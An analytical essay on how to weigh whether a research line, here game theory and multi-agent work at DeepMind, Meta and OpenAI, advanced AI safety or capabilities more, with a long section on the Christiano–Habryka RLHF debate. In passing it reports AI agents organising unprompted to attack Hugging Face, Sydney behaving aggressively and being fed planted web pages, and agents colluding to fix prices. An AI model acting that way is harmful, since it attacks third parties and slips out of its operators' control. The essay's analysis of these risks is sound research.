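# How to judge whether a line of research has advanced AI safety or AI capabilities more, with game theory at AI companies as the worked case

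## What is being judged, and the game-theory research used as the example

AI research can make AI systems safer, so that they cause harm less often or cause less of it. It can also make them more capable, so that they reason, write code and plan better. Much research does both, so judging whether a body of work has helped safety or capabilities more requires comparing how much it has helped each. The answer affects where money and talented people go.

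An assessor usually judges more than a single paper. A line of research is a set of papers, systems and people that share a question or technique, and the assessor treats it as one unit. Game theory at AI companies is a good test case because Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all funded it, and its researchers have described it both as work on cooperation and as a way to build stronger AI.

Different people have to make this judgement at different times. A student choosing a field makes it before doing any of the work. A funder makes it when reading a proposal and again when the grant comes up for renewal. A laboratory makes it when deciding whether to staff a team and, later, whether to publish the team's findings. A critic usually makes it after other people have used the results or ignored them.

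Before research is done, people can only forecast its effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, suggest estimating how much risk would fall if the work succeeded, how few others are working on the problem, and how much progress extra effort would produce. After the research is done, people can look at papers, products and careers. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the researchers had done something else, so even a judgement made afterwards rests partly on guesswork.

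### Safety contribution, capability contribution, net contribution

The safety contribution of a piece of work is how much it lowers the chance or size of harm from AI systems. Its capability contribution is how much it improves what AI systems can do, or how much sooner it brings those improvements. Capability here mainly means general capabilities, which for Hendrycks and Mazeika are things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, rather than skill at one unusual task. The net contribution is the safety contribution minus the harm from the capability contribution. An assessor measures both contributions against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the work.

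A more intelligent model can avoid mistakes more easily, but it can also help a malicious user do more damage. The same capability gain might therefore do a lot of harm, do very little, or even make the world safer.

A single result can advance both safety and capabilities, as the training of language models shows. Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people rate highly. If raters mark down abusive or dangerous answers, the model becomes safer. But raters also like correct and clever answers. As Hendrycks and Mazeika put it, "users prefer smarter models", so training on these preferences can make a model more intelligent in general. They call this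 kind of side effect a capabilities externality.

An example with invented numbers shows how the definitions fit together. Suppose a new training method removes 10 units of expected harm by making models refuse dangerous requests, and adds 6 units by bringing more powerful models to market a year early. Its net contribution is 4 units. If a rival laboratory would have published the same method a month later, nearly all of both effects would have happened anyway, so the net contribution is close to zero, however important the method is.

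### The game theory in brief

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants are the players, and a payoff is a number recording how good an outcome is for one of them. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a DeepMind article, explain the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal for testifying against the other. The payoffs are years in prison, so lower is better:

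| | The other stays silent | The other testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | 1 year each | 3 years for you, none for the other |
| **You testify** | none for you, 3 years for the other | 2 years each |

Whatever the other suspect does, you serve one year less by testifying. You serve no time instead of one year if the other stays silent, and two years instead of three if the other testifies. The other suspect reasons the same way, so both testify and serve two years each. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for the players, as it is here, because both would have served only one year if they had both stayed silent.

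A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, for example, the hiding team scored +1 if all its members stayed out of sight and -1 otherwise, and the seeking team scored the opposite. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, because the two suspects' combined sentence can be two, three or four years. Both can gain by cooperating, but cooperation is difficult to achieve.

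In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that you do not lose on average, whatever your opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses among the three throws at random with equal probability breaks even against anybody. Other games are harder to solve. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in a paper on poker, noted that every finite game has an equilibrium but that nobody knew a fast general method for finding one in two-player games that are not zero-sum.

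Self-play means training an AI system by having it play against copies of itself. Noam Brown, that paper's first author and later a researcher at OpenAI, explains its appeal in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. In a two-player zero-sum game, he says, the copies learn from their mistakes and are guaranteed to converge on the strategy that cannot lose on average. "Guaranteed" is a little strong, because Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) report in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* that one popular learning rule cycles endlessly in some games with hidden information, and converges only after researchers add a correcting term to the payoffs. Brown also says that beyond two-player zero-sum games, the defensive strategy that self-play finds is no longer the one you want.

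In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers train several AI agents by trial and reward in a shared environment. Leibo and colleagues had two agents collect apples and let each fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. When there were plenty of apples, the agents left each other alone. As apples grew scarce, they fired more, and agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity.

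Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a wanted outcome. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth to them. Bidding less than that risks losing the item at a price they would gladly have paid, and bidding more risks winning it at a price above its worth to them.

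Computational social choice is the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and of how hard those rules are to compute or manipulate. Different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Suppose nine people rank options A, B and C. Four rank them A, C, B; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. A wins if only first choices count, but C wins if the options are compared in pairs, because it beats A by five votes to four and B by six to three.

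### The work at three laboratories

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had a Game Theory and Multi-Agent team in London, which described its own research in a 2022 summary by Gemp and colleagues. The team computed equilibria for games with many players. One method approximated an equilibrium for seven players with 21 actions each, a game whose full table of payoffs has over 12 billion entries. The team also designed auctions, trained simulated humanoids to play football, and released OpenSpiel, a free library of games and learning algorithms. In the summary, the team describes cooperation among AI agents, and between agents and people, as a key part of its motivation.

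Meta's game-theory research, begun when the company was still called Facebook, centred on poker and the board game Diplomacy. Brown and Sandholm recall that the founding papers of game theory used poker to illustrate their ideas because it captures the problem of hidden information so well. The two built the program Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. It learned six-player poker by playing millions of hands against itself, Fortune (2019) reported, and then beat leading professionals. Facebook AI put its winnings at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and described the program as building on Libratus, which had beaten professionals at the two-player game in 2017. Diplomacy also requires conversation, because its seven players negotiate before every move. Meta's Cicero, which played at a human level, combined a language model with a planning engine that chose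 the moves and steered what the program said.

OpenAI has worked on multi-agent training in two periods. In the first, its researchers studied small simulated worlds, such as the hide-and-seek game and a chase in which four pursuers learned to cooperate to catch one target. The second began in 2024, when Brown announced that OpenAI was recruiting for a new multi-agent team, which Brown called a path to better reasoning, according to The Decoder. By autumn 2026, Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reported, OpenAI was sometimes training its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach goals together.

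### Two ways to describe the same research

Most safety research is about whether a single AI system behaves as it should. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that this leaves out what happens when many systems interact. Agents may fail to coordinate when they share a goal, come into conflict when their goals differ, or collude where people want them to compete, as sellers do when they fix prices.

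The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it is not enough for each AI agent to behave well individually. If each suspect has an agent that perfectly serves that suspect alone, both agents testify, and both suspects get two years when they could have had one, even though neither agent has malfunctioned. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes what might help, including agents that understand one another, communicate honestly, make credible promises and operate under sensible institutions. Game theory, mechanism design and social choice are the obvious tools for this work, so on this view the research is safety research.

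A more practical argument comes from Cicero. Brown told Latent Space that many safety researchers liked the system because its planner committed it to specific actions, which made its behaviour easier to interpret and steer than that of a language model alone.

The laboratories' own writing offers some support for calling the work capabilities research. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) described competitive multi-agent environments as "stepping stones on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because an agent playing against a copy of itself always faces an equally good opponent and so is always under pressure to improve. In hide-and-seek, this pressure produced six successive strategies and counterstrategies, although the agents received no direct reward for using the objects around them. Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that their work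 on agents that learn by imitating others could lead to "more generally intelligent artificial agents". Mechanism design can also advance capabilities. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Harvard researchers had AI agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, and took the results as support for the idea that better rules can make a group more capable without better individual models.

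How much ability the research has added is much less certain. When OpenAI tested the hide-and-seek agents on other tasks, they did better on many of them, but not drastically. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematical problem, but Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model and declined to give the multi-agent method even a tenth. However, Understanding AI also describes an experiment by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which a team of agents finished a task that a single agent never did.

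The two descriptions are hard to separate because the skills overlap. An agent that can predict what others want can use that to help or exploit them, and Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperating is hard to disentangle from skill at coercing and competing. Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks made the apple-gathering agents more aggressive but made agents cooperate more in a hunting game that rewarded teamwork.

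In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams unprompted and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People can cite the attack to argue that multi-agent research is safety research, because this kind of danger needs study, or that it is capabilities research, because OpenAI had been training its models to work together.

The sources also have a stake in what they claim. Edward Hughes and Kate Larson co-wrote the DeepMind team's summary and both papers that make the safety case, so some of that case comes from people whose own field it justifies. Laboratories that promise a path to general intelligence have an interest in impressing investors and recruits.

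Assessors can use four methods to judge the research without relying on the descriptions. They can estimate what would have happened without the work and credit it only with the difference. They can measure the gains in safety and capabilities and compare them. They can trace the later papers that cite a result and record how it was used. And they can track which teams and products the researchers' skills went into.

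## Deciding which work counts as part of the research line

All four methods require a list of the work being judged. Someone who asks what DeepMind's game theory research did for safety has to decide whether the company's Go program counts, and that decision alone could change the answer. The assessor should therefore write down the list before looking at what the work led to.

### Four possible units

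An assessor can build the list around a team, a technique, a set of named papers or a group of people.

A team is a useful unit for a funder or a manager, who can expand or close it, and its membership is fairly easy to find out. But a team usually works on several subjects, and other people in the company may also work on its main one. In their summary of the DeepMind team's work, Gemp and colleagues note that multi-agent research runs through much of the company, largely because of its work on Go and StarCraft. Neither project was the team's own. Judging the team alone leaves out DeepMind's most famous game-playing results and makes the company's game theory look less like capabilities research.

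Defining the research line by a technique, such as self-play, suits a student deciding what to learn and lets an assessor follow an idea from one company to another. But useful techniques spread, so the list of work soon fills with systems in which self-play mattered little. People are also more likely to remember techniques that worked than ones that failed. Both effects make a technique look more important to safety or capabilities than it was.

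A set of named papers is the easiest unit to check, because a second assessor can repeat the search. It misses software, practical skill and anything the company did not publish. It also favours papers whose titles contain the search terms.

Defining the research line as the work of a group of people recovers some of that skill and unpublished work, but people change subjects. Noam Brown worked on poker and then Diplomacy before joining OpenAI, and counting everything Brown has done there would credit game theory with work that may owe little to it. Companies mostly hire researchers to improve their products, so following the same people for longer probably tilts the count towards capabilities.

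The right unit depends on the decision somebody has to make. Someone deciding whether to renew a grant should assess a team, while someone choosing a field should assess a technique.

### Sorting the DeepMind team's own list

The DeepMind summary is a good place to try this out, because the team itself set out what it worked on. Gemp and colleagues published it in a journal issue on multi-agent research in the United Kingdom, with 27 authors. They used eight headings:

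- computing equilibria
- developing skills such as negotiation
- shaping outcomes through mechanism design
- evaluating players and strategies
- borrowing ideas from nature and human culture
- recasting machine-learning problems as games
- building tests and benchmarks
- solving real-world problems of cooperation

Counting subsections separately, there are 18 topics, which the table sorts by the team's stated purpose. A topic has a safety aim if it is meant to reduce conflict or harm involving AI agents, and a capability aim if it is meant to make agents or machine-learning methods work better or more efficiently. "Neither" covers mathematics, social science and applications in other fields.

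| Aim | Topics |
|---|---|
| Safety | How cooperation evolves; multi-agent research for social good |
| Capability | Training agents when there are too many strategies to list; imitating other agents; methods inspired by nature; machine-learning problems recast as games |
| Neither | Equilibria in games with many players; games with infinitely many players; fixed mechanisms such as auctions; rating strategies; sports analytics |
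| Doubtful | Equilibria in two-player zero-sum games; team formation and alliances; coordination with new partners; modelling opponents and norms; language and communication; mechanisms that adapt to participants; tests and benchmarks |

It is unclear whether some topics belong, because a single project can serve both safety and capabilities. The team trained an agent to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a varied set of partners, and the agent then worked well with people it had never met. Such an agent is less likely to get in people's way, and it is also a better product. The adaptive mechanisms raise a similar problem. In one project, an agent learned to divide the returns from a shared investment by competing for votes against copies of itself, and human players consistently preferred its rules to the alternatives. That could help people keep control of an economy full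 of AI agents, or it could just be a good way to allocate resources.

Other topics are doubtful because the same heading covers different kinds of work. Under language, the team studied how a shared language emerges in a population of agents, which is close to linguistics. It also used the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result among contributors, to choose a smaller vocabulary for language systems to save memory and computing. Under benchmarks, it listed both Melting Pot, which tests how agents behave towards unfamiliar partners, and simulated humanoids learning to run and kick.

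The seven doubtful topics are enough to decide the result. Safety leads by nine topics to four if they all count as safety, and capability leads by eleven to two if they all count as capability. The topics also differ in size, and they are sorted by stated aim, so even an undisputed sort would show only what the team was trying to do, not what effect its work had.

### Counting safety papers

Others have started from safety research and searched for what the companies published on it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, looking for research that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse.

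They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read titles and abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, to decide which were relevant, and kept 80. They sorted each paper into the best fit among 11 categories, and a language model helped check the sorting.

Thirty-one papers were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. The other 11 were split among five smaller categories, and multi-agent safety had none.

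Delaney and colleagues rightly warned against concluding that the companies had done no such work. They named DeepMind's game-theory team as a likely source of relevant research, although they noted that the team did not describe itself in terms of safety. They also explained that their search had missed papers such as those on Melting Pot because some had a first author outside DeepMind, some had no link on DeepMind's website, and a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms.

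The review gave each paper only one category, which hid more game theory. It put debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, under human feedback. The same category included OpenAI's paper on prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Both methods are games between AI systems, so a count of game theory papers would have been at least one, while the count for multi-agent safety was zero.

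Small errors changed the totals a lot. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the review, first reported 61 papers because faulty code had left out some that belonged. IAPS's web page for the review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives that figure.

Even the corrected list had gaps. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the review, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the review had missed about half of the company's work on one kind of interpretability. Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had not turned up in either search, and declined to add them because doing so would be "somewhat ad hoc" and inconsistent between companies. He was probably right, since adding only the papers that somebody complains about would favor the company with the most attentive staff. It would be better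 to widen the search rule and run it again on all three companies.

Later counts miss different kinds of work. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. For most of the sample, they searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so a paper on equilibria in seven-player games would usually be excluded before anyone assessed whether it concerned safety.

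In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 378 blog posts and papers from three companies by title alone. The share about safety seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate blog, which Finke had not searched.

The most recent of these assessments, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies and includes an indicator for technical safety research. The indicator's definition lists interpretability, scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) and dangerous-capability evaluations as examples, but does not mention interaction between agents. So an assessor measuring how much game theory the companies have done for safety will have to list the relevant work by hand.

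### Dates, shared work and missing work

The start date should be when people began working on the question, not when they first succeeded. An account of poker research that starts with Pluribus omits the years of work that made it possible, so it understates the resources the research required. The end date should leave time for others to use the results, and it should be the same for everything being compared. Dates alone can exclude a lot of work. Delaney and colleagues used a start date of January 2022, which ruled out the first Melting Pot paper, from 2021, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, from 2020, regardless of their titles. An end date in mid-2024 would exclude nearly everything from OpenAI's newer multi-agent team.

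Whether work belongs to the research line depends on its content, even if it began at a university and ended at a company. How much of the work to credit to the company is a separate question. Pluribus, for example, counts fully as game theory research, but Carnegie Mellon University shares the credit with Facebook.

Strauss and colleagues divide credit by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets half the paper and half its citations. This cut the companies' total from 2,157 generative-AI papers to 1,527, and the universities' from 6,104 to 3,578. Delaney and colleagues looked at the first author or the company's website. Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* mostly ignored collaborations.

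If a paper has a university first author and three company co-authors, and the company does not list it among its publications, dividing credit equally among the four authors gives the company three-quarters of the paper. Going by the first author's affiliation or by the company's own list gives it nothing. Dividing credit is the fairest of the three rules, although it treats everyone as having done the same amount of work. For a long project, it is better to list the stages separately and record where people did each one.

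Missing work is harder to deal with, because companies choose what to publish. Delaney and colleagues say a company might hold a paper back because it could help a competitor or a foreign government, because it could show attackers how to get around a safeguard, or because nobody wants to write it up. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. A commenter on Finke's post said that the leading laboratories publish hardly any of the research that improves their best models. If so, the public record understates capability contributions more than safety contributions, and judging a research line from its papers will make it seem to have favored safety more than it did.

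Leaving out failed projects also distorts the record. If ten teams try an idea and only the successful one publishes, the idea looks ten times as reliable as it is. The assessor should list every project known to have started, including those that produced nothing, and count the resources each one used. If a project's results are unknown, the assessor should estimate them with a high and a low guess rather than enter zero.

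A list of published research can omit even famous papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They had counted 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative-AI research, so including that paper would have raised the total by nearly three-quarters. Before using any list, an assessor should check that it contains the five or ten works that everyone in the field would expect to see.

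### Three boundaries for the game-theory research

Game theory at AI companies has at least three reasonable definitions. It could mean only systems that play games. It could mean everything published by DeepMind's game-theory team, Meta's poker and Diplomacy researchers, and the team OpenAI began recruiting in 2024. Or it could mean every AI company paper that uses game theory, whoever wrote it.

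| Work | Game-playing systems | Named teams | All uses of game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Go and StarCraft programs | In | Out | In |
| Meta's Pluribus and Cicero | In | In | In |
| OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents | In | Out | In |
| Melting Pot | Out | In | In |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | Out | In | In |
| EigenGame, DeepMind's recasting of a standard data-analysis problem as a game | Out | In | In |
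| Debate between models | Out | Out | In |
| Prover-verifier games | Out | Out | In |

Only Pluribus and Cicero count under all three definitions. Counting only game-playing systems excludes nearly all the work with a safety aim. Counting only the named teams' work excludes Go and StarCraft from the capabilities side and debate from the safety side.

The choice of which work to count can change the verdict even if the score for each piece of work stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Go and StarCraft programs have a net contribution of -5 units, poker and Diplomacy -2, research on cooperation +4, and debate and similar methods +3. Counting only game-playing systems gives a total of -7, so game theory has done harm. Counting only the named teams' work gives +2, so it has done good, and counting all uses of game theory gives zero.

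Someone who picks the boundary after seeing those scores can therefore choose the verdict, and with complete freedom over what to include, they could report anything from -7 to +7. They need not be dishonest to do this. A critic who thinks of game theory as the field that produced superhuman Go will find the narrow boundary obvious, while a researcher who works on cooperation will find it absurd.

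Writing the boundary down first helps only partly, because most people making this judgement already know how Go and Cicero turned out. The assessor should also work out the result under the other reasonable boundaries. If they all give the same answer about whether safety or capabilities advanced more, the choice of boundary did not matter much. If the answer changes, the assessor should say which items changed it, since the real disagreement is about those items.

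The widest boundary best suits the question of what game theory at these companies has done for safety and capabilities, because the question is about a body of ideas rather than one team's budget. But without some limit, that boundary would include every model that has played against a copy of itself. A workable test is to count a method only if it could not exist without the game. Debate passes because it requires two opposing sides. The technique for choosing a vocabulary with the Shapley value also passes, but a language model that merely uses the resulting vocabulary does not.

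## Estimating what would have happened without the work

If one team had never started on a problem, another would often have solved it later, so what the first team changed was mostly the date. To judge a research line against its counterfactual, an assessor estimates how much later each important result would have arrived, and what the delay would have meant for safety and capabilities. The procedure has four steps:

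1. Name the result, specifically enough for two people to agree on whether a rival had it. "Game theory" is too vague, but "a program that negotiates in ordinary language and plays Diplomacy at a human level" will do.
2. List who else was close. A serious rival was asking the same question, had the skills and computing to answer it, and had a reason to want the answer.
3. Estimate how much later the first of those rivals would have succeeded.
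4. Value the delay, counting both the protection people would have gone without and the dangers they would have put off.

For the third step, it is better to consider several possible delays than to guess one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival had a 50% chance of publishing two months later, a 30% chance of publishing 12 months later and a 20% chance of publishing 36 months later. The expected delay is 1 + 3.6 + 7.2 = 11.8 months, and more than half of it comes from the 36-month case, even though that case is the least likely. The assessor should therefore think hardest about the long delays, although they are the hardest to find evidence for.

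The date on which a rival published a result can be a misleading guide to when it would have found the result independently, because the rival may have copied. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Those figures describe whole models rather than single results, but an assessor who measures the delay by comparing publication dates could easily get half the true figure.

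### A simple model of the delay

A formula makes the trade-off explicit:

net = aS − kC

S is the number of months by which a safety result came sooner, and a is the share of developers who use it. C is the number of months by which AI capabilities as a whole came sooner, and k is the harm to safety from each of those months. The answer is measured in months of having the safety result in full use. If k is 5, speeding up capabilities by one month does as much harm as going without the safety result for five months.

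S and C measure different things, even when they come from the same paper. A training method might arrive a year early but bring overall capabilities forward by only two weeks, because it is one improvement among many.

Suppose a = 0.3, S = 12 and C = 0.5, which are also invented values. The safety gain is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 and the harm is 0.5k, so they cancel out when k is 7.2. Two people who agree on every fact about the research could still disagree about whether it did any good, because the net contribution is +1.1 if k is 5 and −1.4 if k is 10.

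The break-even value of k is aS divided by C. The table changes one input at a time:

| Case | a | S | C | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 12 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Few developers use the result | 0.1 | 12 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Nearly all developers use it | 0.9 | 12 | 0.5 | 21.6 |
| A rival was close behind on safety | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nobody else was interested | 0.3 | 36 | 0.5 | 21.6 |
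| Almost no effect on capabilities | 0.3 | 12 | 0.1 | 36 |
| A large effect on capabilities | 0.3 | 12 | 2 | 1.8 |

The break-even k is 0.15 if all the unfavourable values hold at once and 324 if all the favourable ones do. An assessor this unsure about every input has learned very little. But the assessor only needs to know whether k is above or below the break-even value, and that may be easy to judge with better information about the other inputs.

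The k in the formula compares a month of faster capabilities with a month of one particular safety result, so it has to be set separately for each result. A month of a reliable lie detector for AI systems would be worth more than a month of slightly politer chatbots. S should start when people could first benefit from the result, which may be long after publication. The inputs can also depend on one another. Developers are quicker to adopt a safety method that also improves their products, so the feature that raises C may raise a as well.

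### How often scientists duplicate each other's work

Both S and C depend on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have produced the same result soon anyway. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, which shows that duplication happens but not how common it is.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy discusses a database of twin discoveries built by the management researcher Michaël Bikard. An algorithm looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, presumably to credit both for one finding. It found 10,927 cases. PubMed, an index of biomedical research, has 29.3 million papers, so a naive estimate is that only a few papers in every 10,000 have a twin.

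Clancy explains that the true rate must be higher, because the algorithm detects a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three later papers cite both. It also misses any team that gave up after learning that another team had got the result first, and an assessor would want to count that team as a replacement.

Studies of races show what happens when a rival does exist. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a repository where biologists deposit protein structures, to find teams racing to work out the same structure. It covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017 (Kellogg Insight, 2025). Teams that lost received 21% fewer citations. An earlier version of the paper reported that losing made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all (Hill and Stein, 2023).

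In these races, a second team nearly always solved the structure too, so the winner's counterfactual contribution was only the time between the two results. The study does not show how many structures had only one team working on them, because it included only races.

Important results seem to attract more rivals. Stein (2021), in research with Hill, found that protein structures with more scientific potential drew more competition, and teams finished them faster but less carefully, producing lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. A team that joins a crowded race may therefore bring the result forward only slightly while pushing everyone to rush.

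These percentages probably do not carry over to AI research, where results are harder to compare than protein structures, each of which has a right answer. But we can reasonably infer that more people pursue results with obvious commercial value, which would make C smaller than it first appears, and that fewer pursue safety results nobody can sell, which would make S larger. That inference favours safety research with small side effects on capabilities, though it is less reassuring about a safety method that turns out to be worth billions of dollars.

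### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

RLHF may be such a method. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make AI systems safer. He defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, where the essay appeared, disputed his defense in the comments.

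Christiano argued that researchers needed to build a basic way of training AI on human judgements before they could study how it fails. More ambitious safety methods, including debate, use the same techniques. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical.

Christiano thought that RLHF had not yet added much to companies' income, because developers could get nearly the same results from imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also doubted that less useful AI would add much safety, which is an argument for a low k in the formula. He thought people would underestimate what the models could do, then invest faster when they found out.

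In a footnote added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Habryka found the original essay baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Habryka thought these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and attributed most of that to RLHF.

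Habryka also did not think that anyone else was about to do it. Habryka said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half), and that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system in that time. Anthropic had built one, but it hardly counted as an independent rival because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

#### Whether there was a good substitute

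Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient chatbot and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. The public would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

As evidence, Christiano pointed to OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used RLHF only on 003, and comparisons suggested a real but modest improvement. Habryka answered that supervised training gave developers much less control than RLHF, particularly over offensive answers, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

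The comparison was also less controlled than it looked. Other commenters noted that OpenAI had trained 002 on the model's own answers that human reviewers rated highest. That is already a way of learning from human ratings, and some people would call it a form of reinforcement learning. OpenAI may also have changed other things in 003.

The answer depends partly on how the result is named in the first step of the procedure. If the result is "training language models on human ratings", 002 cannot serve as the substitute because it used that too. If the result is the particular method used for 003, in which a second model learns to predict the ratings and the language model is trained to produce text the second model rates highly, 002 is a fairly good substitute. Christiano and Habryka never settled which result they were discussing.

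They also disagreed about who would have replaced Christiano. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, and said he would "pretty obviously" have done the same work or something equally good. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka was right to ask for an example of an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano, because that would have been better evidence.

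#### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, also known as Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot was sometimes aggressive towards users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney was a product of the next-best alternative to RLHF, and it was "economically unviable".

Gwern added that average scores on ordinary tests are weak evidence of how a model behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. That is a good objection to Christiano's comparison of 002 and 003, because companies decide whether to release a product partly by how bad its worst answers are.

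Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF itself, though. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. It could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. A single poor product doesn't show how well a careful competitor would have done with the same method.

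#### How far apart they really were

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, then learned that Habryka was counting total AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was probably willing to accept $10 billion as a 2% to 5% increase in that total. Another commenter thought the total was inflated, because $50 billion at a single company would pay for about 55,000 more people and their equipment, and such companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 people.

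Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16, partly because money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, perhaps making each dollar three to five times as harmful. People who set "a few days" against "8 to 16 weeks" are comparing different things:

| What is being estimated | Christiano | Habryka |
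|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, because substitutes were nearly as good | At least half |

Habryka's range is four to eight times Christiano's on the one quantity they both estimated. The larger gap comes from the question of substitutes. Taking half of Habryka's figure gives four to eight weeks for RLHF.

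The estimate of C can change the verdict on RLHF. Suppose a is 1, since chatbot developers adopted RLHF widely, and S is 12, a number invented for illustration. If C is a tenth of a month, close to Christiano's few days, the break-even k is 120, and RLHF looks good to almost anyone. If C is one or two months, the break-even k is 12 or 6, and reasonable people could disagree.

Christiano gave a reason to doubt that S was so large. Most of the follow-up safety work went poorly on GPT-3 and only started working with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models roughly a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. Safety researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF, since having the tool early helps little if nobody can use it until later.

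#### What later training practice shows

Developers kept the reinforcement learning stage and used it for more purposes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that this stage of training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless.

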